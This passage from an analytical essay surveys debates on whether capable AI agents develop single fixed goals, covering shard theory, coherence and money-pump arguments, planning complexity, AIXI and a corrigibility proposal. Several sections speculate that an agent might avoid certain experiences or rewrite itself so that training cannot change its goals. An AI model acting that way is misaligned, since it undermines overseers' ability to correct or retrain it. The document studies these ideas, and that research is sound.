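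Another commenter doubted that training would follow such a path. Training would not change an agent that scores perfectly, and such an agent could be either a wrapper-mind aimed at the objective or a collection of drives that succeeds at every training task. Training might therefore never produce a wrapper-mind, even though it wouldn't change one that already existed. This commenter also suggested that an agent could set itself the goal of winning at Go whenever it played Go, which might save space because it would not need to store a more general objective. Ruthenis asked what would set the agent's goal when it met something new. That question does need an answer for an agent with many drives, but one possible answer is that the goal comes from whichever drive the new situation triggers.

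### Does training have to aim the generator?

The longest disagreement was over how much control training has. The commenter who had raised the worry about circularity pointed out that training can only reward what an agent actually does, so the agent's behaviour affects what it learns. Suppose the boat in CoastRunners goes round in circles early in training and scores points for it. The points reinforce the circling, so the boat seldom reaches the finishing line and training can rarely reward finishing.

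The commenter's next example was MuZero, a chess-playing program that has learned to protect its king. Suppose its trainers now reward it only for sending the king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns. Because it never makes such moves, it never receives the reward, and its habits don't change. A more capable agent might deliberately avoid certain experiences to stop training from changing its goals.

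Ruthenis replied that these examples explain how a useless habit can survive, but not how an ability can improve. If the boat always circles once before winning, training may never remove the circle. But training will favour shorter circles, because they interfere less with winning. The boat will never learn to circle more elegantly for its own sake. The chess program in the example gets no reward, so it doesn't get better at anything. An agent could improve its generator for its own purposes only if it understood its training well enough to manipulate the rewards. Ruthenis thinks that this understanding would require an advanced generator, and that training would have shaped that generator around the objective before the agent could interfere.

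The commenter doubted that the generator's skill and its aim were so closely connected. Learning to solve problems is useful for almost any goal, and much of what an agent learns while pursuing one goal carries over to others. Ines may have learned to read timetables to visit friends, but the skill is just as useful for getting to the hospital. Training could reward an agent's growing skill without changing the goals it developed that skill for.

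They also disagreed about whether a pattern of rewards points to one goal. The commenter thought this depends on the learner as well as the rewards. A dog learns to sit for treats partly because it likes treats and already tries different things to get them. Another animal might learn something else from the same rewards.

Ruthenis's case depends on the claim that training can't strengthen the generator much without also aiming it at the objective. He argues that rewarding creativity alone would not work because most new behaviour is useless. Training has to select creativity that serves some purpose, and he can see no candidate for that purpose except the objective. The commenter answered that the agent can also judge by its own goals whether a new idea is useful. If so, two agents could become equally resourceful while one had a single fixed goal and the other had many.

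Ruthenis had already softened his position elsewhere in the thread. Another commenter asked whether he meant only that varied training is one influence among several pushing agents towards becoming wrapper-minds, and he answered, "Yes, absolutely". The arguments in the thread support this weaker claim better than the claim that training necessarily produces wrapper-minds. The reply about making coffee depends on neither claim. An agent with one fixed goal can act mostly on habits and review them once a month, as Ines does, even if training seldom produces such agents.

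## The case that an agent's goals are many and change over time

The objection that an agent's goals are many and change over time would hold even if the agent had unlimited computing power. Even if Ines could instantly work out how every act would affect the number of lives saved, she might care about something else at sixty. In 2022 nostalgebraist asked other writers on AI safety why they assumed that an advanced AI would have a goal that never changes.

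### What the wrapper adds

The fixed-goal wrapper, as nostalgebraist describes it, combines several assumptions. The AI has one unchangeable goal, and it has, or behaves as if it has, an outermost loop that decides which of its abilities to use for that goal at any moment, and how. Each ability is itself a powerful optimiser for some subgoal, such as winning at chess or working out what another person is thinking. The loop controls the abilities, but nothing the AI learns by using them can change the goal.

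In this picture, the AI's abilities explain its success. If it plays chess well, it does so because it has a good chess routine, since the goal of making as many paperclips as possible doesn't help it choose a move. The same is true of broader abilities, such as planning or proving theorems. nostalgebraist asks why a capable AI would need the loop as well.

One possible answer is that something has to connect the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI describes a kind of reasoning that follows effects from one area of life into another. For example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a hired car to fetch milk from the supermarket. nostalgebraist agrees that people can reason like this, but they can do so without any loop that directs the rest of their life.

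Humans are nostalgebraist's main evidence. They became far more capable than other apes, and writers on AI often treat that jump as a model of what AI might do. But people's goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist sees no reason to think that humans are closer to having a wrapper than other apes are. This single case shows only that an agent can become very capable without a wrapper, and an agent with one might do better still.

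One commenter proposed defining an agent's goal broadly enough that it never changes. A nine-year-old boy who is bored by girls will probably feel differently in five years, but if whatever changes his preferences counts as part of his utility function, that function stays the same from birth. It would then have to cover everything that could ever change his mind, including the commenter's example of a cosmic ray that hits his brain when he is seven. Such a function is as useless for prediction as one that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does.

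### Values that depend on the situation

The AI researcher Quintin Pope answered nostalgebraist by arguing that a learning system has something closer to a continuous distribution over many possible values, rather than a discrete set of goals. Which values guide the system depends strongly on the situation, and the distribution changes as the system meets new situations. Training produces this distribution because it reinforces whatever computations were useful in the situations that came up. Pope compares asking which of an agent's values is the true one to asking which draw from a bell curve is the true one.

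Pope helped to develop *shard theory*, which calls each of these learned influences on decisions a shard. A shard affects what the agent does in contexts like those where the agent learned it. Ines wants to comfort a patient when he cries and to win when she plays chess, and neither desire has to serve the other or a third goal.

DragonGod agrees with this account and argues against "strong coherence", the idea that an intelligent system chooses whatever maximises a single, simple utility function. DragonGod thinks it is more accurate to say that such a system carries out the kinds of thinking that scored well during its training. DragonGod grants that an agent could maximise expected utility, but sees no reason to infer that agents will.

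Pope also thinks that an agent's present values can give it good reasons to adopt a new one. His example is a person who considers becoming a utilitarian. Suppose Ines grew up believing that she shouldn't steal or kill and should be nice to people. She now has £500 to give to charity, and these values hardly help her choose, because every charity on her list helps people. Then she reads about classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. This gives her a way to compare a charity that trains guide dogs with one that supplies malaria nets.

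Unfortunately, it also applies to questions she had already settled. It might require her to kill a healthy visitor if his organs would save five patients. If she adopted it without limits, it would override her rule against killing.

So she looks for cases in which utilitarianism conflicts with her older values. Each time she finds one, she can modify the theory, limit it to certain situations or give it up. After considering the case of the visitor's organs, she might adopt rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would produce the most happiness if everyone followed them. After considering the case of drugging patients into bliss against their will, she might adopt preference utilitarianism, which counts what people want instead of how happy they are. Or she might keep the original theory and use it only to choose charities. Pope thinks moral philosophy consists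 of this process, and that any system able to learn values will probably do something like it.

In the first round, Ines judged by her old values alone, so a defender of a fixed goal could reasonably say that she only discovered what her existing goal implied. In the next round, however, she will also judge by her new value. After twenty rounds she could have values that she would have rejected at the start, even though she approved of every change when she made it.

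Pope does expect agents to become more consistent in one respect. He distinguishes adopting new values from *value reflection*, in which an agent finds better trade-offs among the values it already has. A trade-off is *Pareto-optimal* if the agent can't serve one value better without serving another worse. Pope thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle on a Pareto-optimal policy and then act as though it had a single utility function. It could still adopt a new value when it met a new kind of problem.

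### The werewolf argument

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, accepts that an agent's goals may be unstable at first, but he expects them to become more stable, either because the agent modifies itself or because training or evolution favours agents with stable goals. He argues that an agent with stable goals is better at steering the future.

He compares an agent whose goals change to a group of agents fighting over the same resources. In his example, Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain the werewolf up, cure herself or brainwash her other self. The werewolf would have similar reasons to get rid of human-Alice. If either succeeds completely, only one set of goals remains.

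They might also make a deal. Suppose human-Alice keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off. Say that each values a month with the switch in her preferred position at 10, that each gets her way half the time, and that fighting over the switch reduces each one's total by 2. Each ends up with 3. If they shared the time equally without fighting, each would get 5. Bensinger suggests that they could modify Alice into a new agent that pursues a compromise between their two utility functions. The new agent would have one stable goal, which neither Alice had before.

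Bensinger's argument doesn't require Alice to start with a stable goal. Both versions of her can see that a single fixed goal would be best, though each would like it to be her own. Bensinger thus offers an explanation of how an agent would get a wrapper. nostalgebraist had pointed out that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but that this doesn't explain where the wrapper came from.

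### When an agent would fix its goals

Alice can look up the date of the next full moon, but most changes in what people care about come without that kind of warning. Ines can't guard against a passion for medieval churches that she has never imagined having. She could try to block every change, but that would also block changes she would welcome, such as learning how to choose between charities.

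A cure or a merger would also require Alice to edit her own motives, whereas a chain restrains the werewolf without changing what she wants. People have only crude ways of editing their motives, such as making promises or avoiding certain friends. One reader objected that Bensinger's argument seems to predict that people would already be thoroughly strategic, which they are not. But Bensinger's claim is about sufficiently capable agents, and an AI that could rewrite its own parameters might have abilities that Alice lacks, though it would still have to know which parameters to change.

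If training or evolution stabilises an agent's goals, the agent needs neither foresight nor the ability to edit itself. But this requires stable goals to make agents more successful, which nostalgebraist doubts. An optimiser that pursues an exact objective with nothing to check it tends to find extreme options, which score well on that objective and badly on almost any other. nostalgebraist uses gradient descent every day, but never as the outermost loop, and the process works because somebody can revise the objective. After a training run, for example, nostalgebraist may find that the model has merely memorised its examples, or that it runs ten times slower than the last one for a tiny improvement, and will then change the data or the target.

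Another commenter replied that training could still produce single-minded optimisers, because an agent might go to extremes only in situations its training never covered.

Even an agent that could keep its goals fixed might not want to. The usual argument that it would want to is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die and would kill them if he took it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, extends this argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If an agent has no power to get what it wants, it makes no difference what its goal changes to. If it could shape the world perfectly to its goal, changing that goal could not improve things by its current standards, and many changes would make them worse. Ngo therefore accepts that very intelligent agents are unlikely to change their goals much, though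 he rejects other arguments for expecting them to be consistent.

Gandhi, however, cares about what happens after he takes the pill. In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one participant suggested that an agent could have a "shallow" terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake but doesn't care about in the way Gandhi cares about murder. The participant had not worked out how to build such an agent. The retired engineer who moves from crosswords to train connections to bridge resembles one. On Monday he wants to finish Monday's crossword, and that gives him no reason to stop himself from preferring bridge on Tuesday. Alice's two selves, by contrast, agree about stability only because each cares what Alice does when the other is in charge.

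An agent that fixes its goal may also fix the wrong one. nostalgebraist asks whether readers would turn themselves into superintelligent maximisers with no guarantee that the new goal matched what they cared about. They obviously wouldn't, and a capable AI with a mixture of goals would face the same choice. A commenter thought it would be fairer to ask whether they would build such a maximiser given every guarantee they wanted and unlimited time to get it right. Anyone who answers yes would accept a fixed goal once the methods were good enough. But the guarantee would be hard to get for an agent like Pope's, which expects to meet problems that its present values don't cover, because it would have to know in advance what it would come to care about.

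### Money pumps

Another common argument for expecting capable agents to have something like a single goal is that inconsistent preferences can cause losses. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who would pay a cent each time to swap his slice for one he likes better. He starts with a dollar and a slice of mushroom pizza. He pays a cent to swap the slice for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom, which leaves him with 97 cents. After 33 rounds he has one cent and the same kind of slice he started with.

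A trader who exploits someone like this is running a *money pump*. No set of scores could describe the man's tastes, because they would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{onion})>u(\text{pineapple})>u(\text{mushroom})>u(\text{onion})$$

and nothing can score higher than itself.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when scores are possible. They considered *lotteries*, each of which gives outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the expected utility of a lottery:

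$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$$

They proved that some utility function *u* ranks all lotteries as an agent does if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
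- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

The pizza eater violates transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for the first three axioms as requirements of rationality. Yudkowsky instead predicts that strong enough optimisation will remove any inconsistency that people could spot and that leaves the agent worse off, so very capable agents will look to us like maximisers of expected utility.

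### Consistent preferences without a goal

Rohin Shah replied that we learn almost nothing about an agent from the fact that it looks like such a maximiser, because even a creature that just twitches on the ground looks like one, and nobody would say it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

If an agent can have preferences over whole histories, no series of choices can prove it inconsistent. Ngo shows how this affects the money pump. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has spent $150 on nothing if she cares only about which city she is in, but she may care about the whole course of events and like travelling in a circle. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an AI Impacts essay in which Grace sets out Shah's argument, an imaginary airline boasts that it has money-pumped a passenger,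 who isn't worried.

Yudkowsky could insist that only the state of the world at each moment counts, but Ngo thinks this would rule out reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether the writer has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, since she is older and remembers the journey. The axioms don't settle which of these differences matter, so somebody has to decide that before her trip can count as a waste of money.

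A commenter defended the original argument by saying that training which grades an agent on its results will penalise one that runs in circles, much as evolution has done with animals. This is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that it adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, and the evidence for this premise comes from how people train AI. Shah thinks that people will probably build goal-directed AI, but denies that these theorems show that they will. The title of Grace's essay indicates that she still thinks the arguments imply some pressure towards goals.

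The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't establish that agents must maximise expected utility or else suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The link between the axioms of expected utility theory and losses comes from money-pump arguments, which need assumptions of their own.

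Thornley concentrates on completeness. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg, just as an extra dollar would decide between two pots of ten dollars. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

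A trader might try to exploit the gap. The woman swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. She doesn't like what she gets any less in either swap, but she has lost a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

Thornley proves that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. The rule also requires her to remember what she has turned down. An agent who follows it would object to a commenter's proposal to complete any gap in her preferences by trading in whichever direction was profitable. The commenter had assumed that an agent with no preference wouldn't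 object. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against her. An agent that can't fully weigh its several values against one another, as may be true of Pope's agents, could therefore keep the gaps in its preferences without being exploited.

### Consistent today, different tomorrow

The axioms concern what an agent prefers at a single time. Ngo points out that no coherence theory requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. The calculating Ines might wake on her fortieth birthday caring only about medieval churches. If she paid £1,000 at thirty-nine to move from a cathedral town to a city with a large hospital, and pays another £1,000 at forty to move back, then like the pizza eater she has paid to end up where she started. But her preferences satisfied all four axioms on every day of her life.

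She has still lost £2,000, and the younger Ines might have saved some of it if she had foreseen the change. She could have worked at the hospital for a year without moving, or tried to prevent the change. This is the werewolf argument again, and it works only if she could foresee the change, could stop it and was willing to accept the sacrifices needed to stop it.

One commenter argued for a weaker kind of consistency. If an agent has a large effect on the world, its actions must have added up to that effect, so they must have been consistent to that extent. Someone who takes ten years to build a hospital can't switch to building churches every other month. This is a reason for an agent to keep a goal for as long as its projects take, but it doesn't show that all its projects must serve the same goal. A woman could build a hospital in her thirties and restore a church in her forties.

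## What complexity theory proves about planning

DragonGod relied on intuition for the claim that every method of planning would need an impossible amount of computation. Proofs in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, show that some kinds of planning are slow for every possible method and that no computer can do others at all. But most of these proofs concern a planner that must find the best plan, or one provably close to it, for every problem it could be given.

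### Easy, hard and impossible problems

Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with *n*, the length of the problem's description. A method is *polynomial* if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If the time grows like n³, for example, doubling *n* multiplies the time by eight. An exponential method, whose time grows like 2^n, takes twice as long each time *n* goes up by one. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial method solves, and theorists treat these as tractable.

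Suppose Ines wants a menu that suits ten friends. Each friend has three wishes, such as fish, wine or no nuts, and is content with any menu that meets at least one of them. Checking a menu takes a minute, but finding a good one may take far longer, because there are 2^n possible menus if each of *n* items can be served or left out. The class NP contains problems like this, whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. The menu problem, which logicians call 3SAT, is NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for it or proved that none exists, though most theorists expect that none does.

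The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of *n* moves. The player needs a winning response to every move the opponent might make, so finding one winning sequence of moves isn't enough. A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

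EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain that EXP-hard problems are certainly intractable, because EXP has been proved larger than P, while PSPACE-hard problems are only apparently intractable, because nobody has proved the same of PSPACE. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

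### When the agent sees everything that matters

The standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. How the agent reached its current state makes no difference to what happens next.

Ines is looking after a patient who may have a blood clot. An untreated clot kills one patient in ten. A drug removes the clot but kills two patients in a hundred. If Ines can see whether there is a clot, she should give the drug only when there is one. In a problem with many steps, she can work backwards from the last one, a method called dynamic programming. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the running time of dynamic programming as proportional to K⁴ when there are at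 most *K* states, *K* actions and *K* steps. With a thousand of each, that is about 10¹² operations, which an ordinary computer can manage.

An agent whose world fits into a table of modest size can pursue a single goal perfectly by doing all its searching before it starts and then looking up each action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that these planning problems are among the hardest in P, so splitting the work among many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much.

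However, the table doubles in size with each yes-or-no fact that Ines takes into account. She could describe the same world far more briefly by listing, for each fact, the few others that affect it, but the running time is polynomial in the size of the table, not the length of the shorter description. Lusena and colleagues report that for problems described in this shorter form, even getting within a fixed amount of the best possible reward is EXP-hard. This means that no polynomial-time method can do it for all such problems, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

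### When part of the state is hidden

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only observations that depend on the state, not the state itself. Dobson and colleagues give Battleship and deciding when to feed a baby as examples. A parent has to guess the baby's hunger from its fussiness and the time since its last feed.

Usually Ines can't see a clot either. Suppose that one patient in ten like hers has one, and that a quick test comes out positive for 80 per cent of patients with a clot and 20 per cent of those without. The drug is worth giving if the probability of a clot is above 20 per cent, because above that point the clot's one-in-ten risk outweighs the drug's two in a hundred. After one positive test the probability is 31 per cent, so she should give the drug. After a negative test followed by a positive one, the probability is back to 10 per cent, so she should wait.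 The latest result is positive in both cases, but the right action is different, so she has to take the earlier tests into account.

In general the agent keeps a *belief* b(s), the probability it gives to each state *s*. After action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;K(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here *T* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and *K* is the probability of observing *o* there. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the choice, so the agent could plan over beliefs instead of histories. But there are too many of both. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations each hour, an eight-hour shift has 10^16 possible histories. Beliefs vary continuously, and the number of points in a grid fine enough to cover them grows exponentially with the number of states.

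Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete. This case is easier because the agent needs only a list of actions, not a plan for every possible observation.

They also showed that no agent with polynomial time and memory can carry out the best policy in every such problem, even after unlimited computing in advance. Like most hardness results, this depends on an assumption about complexity classes that theorists believe but haven't proved. The theorem is a difficulty for DragonGod's account, in which evolution or training does the calculation that the agent can't, because in the hardest cases no agent with polynomial time and memory could store and use the resulting policy. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial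 Time*, showed under a stronger assumption that even nearly optimal policies sometimes have no short description.

An alternative is to look for the best policy that is small enough to store. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in a lower class than PSPACE, but one that still includes all of NP. Finding a good stored policy is therefore hard in the worst case, as search is, so worst-case results give no reason to expect an agent to rely on one rather than the other.

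### When there is no last step

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can always decide whether an agent has a plan whose probability of success is above a given threshold, if the agent runs for an unlimited time and has only probabilistic information about the state. The proof adapts an older result about machines that read a string of letters and jump at random between states. No program can always decide whether some string leads such a machine to an accepting state with high enough probability. The string is like a list of actions that an agent carries out without observing the results.

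The abstract of that paper extends the result to approximate planning in general, but the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), extends it only to objectives without discounting. An agent discounts if it gives a reward less weight the later it comes. Suppose rewards are at most 1 a day and each day's reward counts 1 per cent less than the previous day's. Then all rewards after the first 917 days add up to less than 0.01, so a planner that can tolerate an error of 0.01 can ignore them. The remaining problem has a finite number of steps and is decidable, though it may be very hard.

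Undecidability therefore matters for an agent that cares equally about every future year and must know exactly whether its plan is good enough. An agent doesn't have to answer that question if it has a limited lifespan, or if it discounts the future and accepts a small error.

### A planner that ignores the number of states

An agent can plan without going through every state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a planner for fully observed problems that needs only a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

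From the current state, the planner tries each of its *k* actions *C* times in the simulator. It does the same from every state that results, down to a depth of *H* steps. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action:

$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s'_i)\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The agent takes the best first action, observes the resulting state and searches again. It is a global optimiser in DragonGod's sense, because it chooses every action by searching for what best serves one fixed reward.

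The planner's running time doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. But the running time is proportional to (kC)^H, so it grows exponentially with H, the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

To guarantee a total value within ε of the best possible, when no single reward exceeds R, Kearns and colleagues set

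$$V=\frac{R}{1-\gamma},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4},\qquad H=\Big\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V}\Big\rceil$$

$$C=\frac{V^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(2H\ln\frac{kHV^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{R}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, *V* is 10, λ is 0.00025, *H* is 101 and *C* is about 8.6 × 10^12. The planner then needs about 10^1337 steps to choose one action. Sampling less at greater depths reduces this to its square root, roughly 10^668, which is still infeasible.

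Most of that number comes from conservative estimates in the proof. Kearns and colleagues also proved a lower bound, using a problem in which each action leads left or right down a branching tree and only one randomly chosen leaf has a reward. Nothing in the tree indicates where the reward is, so a planner has to visit a large share of the leaves. With the same discount factor and error, the tree has about 22 levels and 4 million leaves, and a laptop could check them all. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has 229 levels and about 10^69 leaves. If the agent plans minute by minute and discounts a reward one waking day away to a tenth of its value, the tree has about 10^289 leaves.

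Exhaustive search is therefore practical only for an impatient agent. The planner can search less thoroughly, however. With two actions, three samples of each and a depth of ten, its tree has about 60 million branches. If the result of each action is certain, one sample of each is enough, and if the planner can reach only a few states, it can merge branches that lead to the same state. It can also stop much earlier and use a learned estimate of future value at the bottom of the tree, as AlphaGo does, although the accuracy of that estimate then limits the quality of its choices.

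### AIXI

The planners so far know the probabilities in their world, or have a simulator that does. *AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, starts with no such knowledge. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about any environment a program could generate and chooses each action to maximise its expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step *k*:

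$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum on the right runs over every program *q* that, when run on a universal computer *U*, would produce these observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the agent's actions. A program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^-ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rest of the formula takes the agent's best action at each step up to *m* and averages over the environment's possible responses.

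AIXI is about as pure a global optimiser as anyone has defined, but no computer can run it. To compute its sum over programs, it would have to know which of them ever produce the right output, which leads to the halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though an observer may never know when it has settled. A version of AIXI that accepts a small error is limit computable, but no program can always find such a nearly optimal policy and stop.

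Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It is designed to do at least as well as any program that is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps to choose an action, provided there is a proof that the program never overestimates its own performance. AIXItl's running time per action is on the order of t·2^l. When *l* is 400 bits, about fifty characters of text, 2^l is around 10^120, as large as Lloyd's estimate of all the operations in the history of the universe.

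AIXI also has the advantage of standing outside its environment, which no real agent can do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its world can't store a complete model of that world, and some of what the model leaves out may matter.

These results rule out one ideal, an agent that begins with almost no assumptions and does nearly as well as possible in every computable world. Ines begins with many assumptions, some from a nervous system that evolution fitted to this world and others from four years of nursing school, so she doesn't have to give any weight to far-fetched hypotheses about her patients.

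### Are real problems like the worst cases?

Theorists prove that a problem is hard by building awkward examples of it. Golowich and colleagues noticed that in the simpler of the two constructions in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's paper, the agent receives no information about the hidden state. Ines, by contrast, gets information from thermometers, blood tests and patients' complaints. Lusena and colleagues also stress that fast methods may do well on many POMDPs, though nobody can guarantee that they will do well on all of them.

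Lusena and colleagues showed that asking only for a good plan, instead of the best one, does not restore the guarantee. To illustrate their argument with Ines's dinner, suppose she now cooks for one friend an evening, drawn at random from the ten, for a hundred evenings. She never finds out who came or whether they were content, and she wins only if all hundred evenings go well. If one menu suits all ten friends, she can serve it every night and win for certain. If no such menu exists, every menu disappoints at least one of the ten, so her chance of winning is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

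Suppose some fast planner always found a plan with at least half the best possible chance of winning. Its plan would win at least half the time if some menu suited everybody, and almost never otherwise. The planner would therefore solve the menu problem, which is NP-hard. The same argument works for any other fraction.

For agents that remember their observations, Lusena and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value unless P equals PSPACE. Golowich and colleagues note that guaranteeing a value within a small constant of the best is just as hard. Among policies that choose an action from the latest observation alone, no polynomial-time method can always find one that is even as good as the average unless P equals NP.

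So approximation alone doesn't help, but approximation together with informative observations does. Dobson and colleagues call a problem *ρ-decodable* if, whatever the hidden state is, a guess based on the latest observation names it correctly with probability at least ρ. Suppose ρ is one half. Over twenty steps, the chance that every guess was wrong is about one in a million. The planner can't tell which guesses were right. But if it knew when the last right one came, it could work out its belief from what has happened since. So it keeps a probability for each possible time and can forget nearly everything else. With *S* states, *A* actions, *O* observations and *H* steps, Dobson and colleagues' method comes within ε of the best total reward in a time of at most

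$$\text{poly}(\text{input size})\cdot\left(\frac{C_1\,AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

where the *C*s are constants. For a fixed ρ the exponent grows only logarithmically, and theorists call such a running time *quasipolynomial*. For a problem of size 1,000, a quasipolynomial time might be 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. Golowich and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result under a stronger condition on the observations. They also proved that no method can do much better, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

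The more of the state the agent must guess, the less this helps. A blind guess among *S* states is right with probability 1/*S*, so every problem is decodable to that degree, but the exponent then grows in proportion to *S* and the method is exponential again. Ines might often guess right about a single clot but would practically never guess right about 400 separate facts at once. The theorem therefore suits a model with a modest number of states, and she has to choose which facts to put in it. A real agent can also improve its observations. Golowich and colleagues mention adding more or better sensors, and Ines can order a scan.

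An agent can still have one fixed goal and plan for it as well as it can, but these results mean that no one can guarantee its plans will always be close to optimal.

### Guarantees about AI systems

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers for the 2026 meeting of the AI conference AAAI that apply complexity theory to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The first paper concerns the difficulty of agreeing on objectives rather than pursuing them. It treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they nearly agree about a set of objectives. In the worst case, the amount of communication grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of participants, even if all the participants are perfectly rational. If they have limited computing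 power and learn by sampling the world, the work needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially with the number of states, because some important events are rare.

The second paper, on *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off), is closer to planning. No program can check whether an arbitrary AI, which may have been hacked, will stay safe for an unlimited time. For any fixed number of steps, a polynomial-time method that uses random sampling can. As in Madani and colleagues' work, the problem is undecidable because there is no last step and the checker has to handle every possible program. People may still be able to prove that a particular AI is safe.

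The paper proposes an AI with five separate objectives in strict order of priority. The first four are deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact on the world, and the AI's task comes last. A commenter objected that an agent which maximises expected value under this ordering would in practice attend only to its first objective, since the slightest expected gain there outweighs everything below it. The author replied that the first four objectives test only the next action, so only the task requires planning far ahead. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that was so short-sighted about its first four objectives. Such an AI wouldn't be a global optimiser, because its most important objectives would limit its search instead of directing it.

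### Chaos

A faster computer could in principle overcome some of the limits above, but chaos limits how much an agent can know. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows at rate *r*, then after time *t* it is about

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0e^{rt},\qquad\text{so forecasts are useful until}\qquad t\approx\frac1r\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

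where Δ is the largest error the agent can tolerate.

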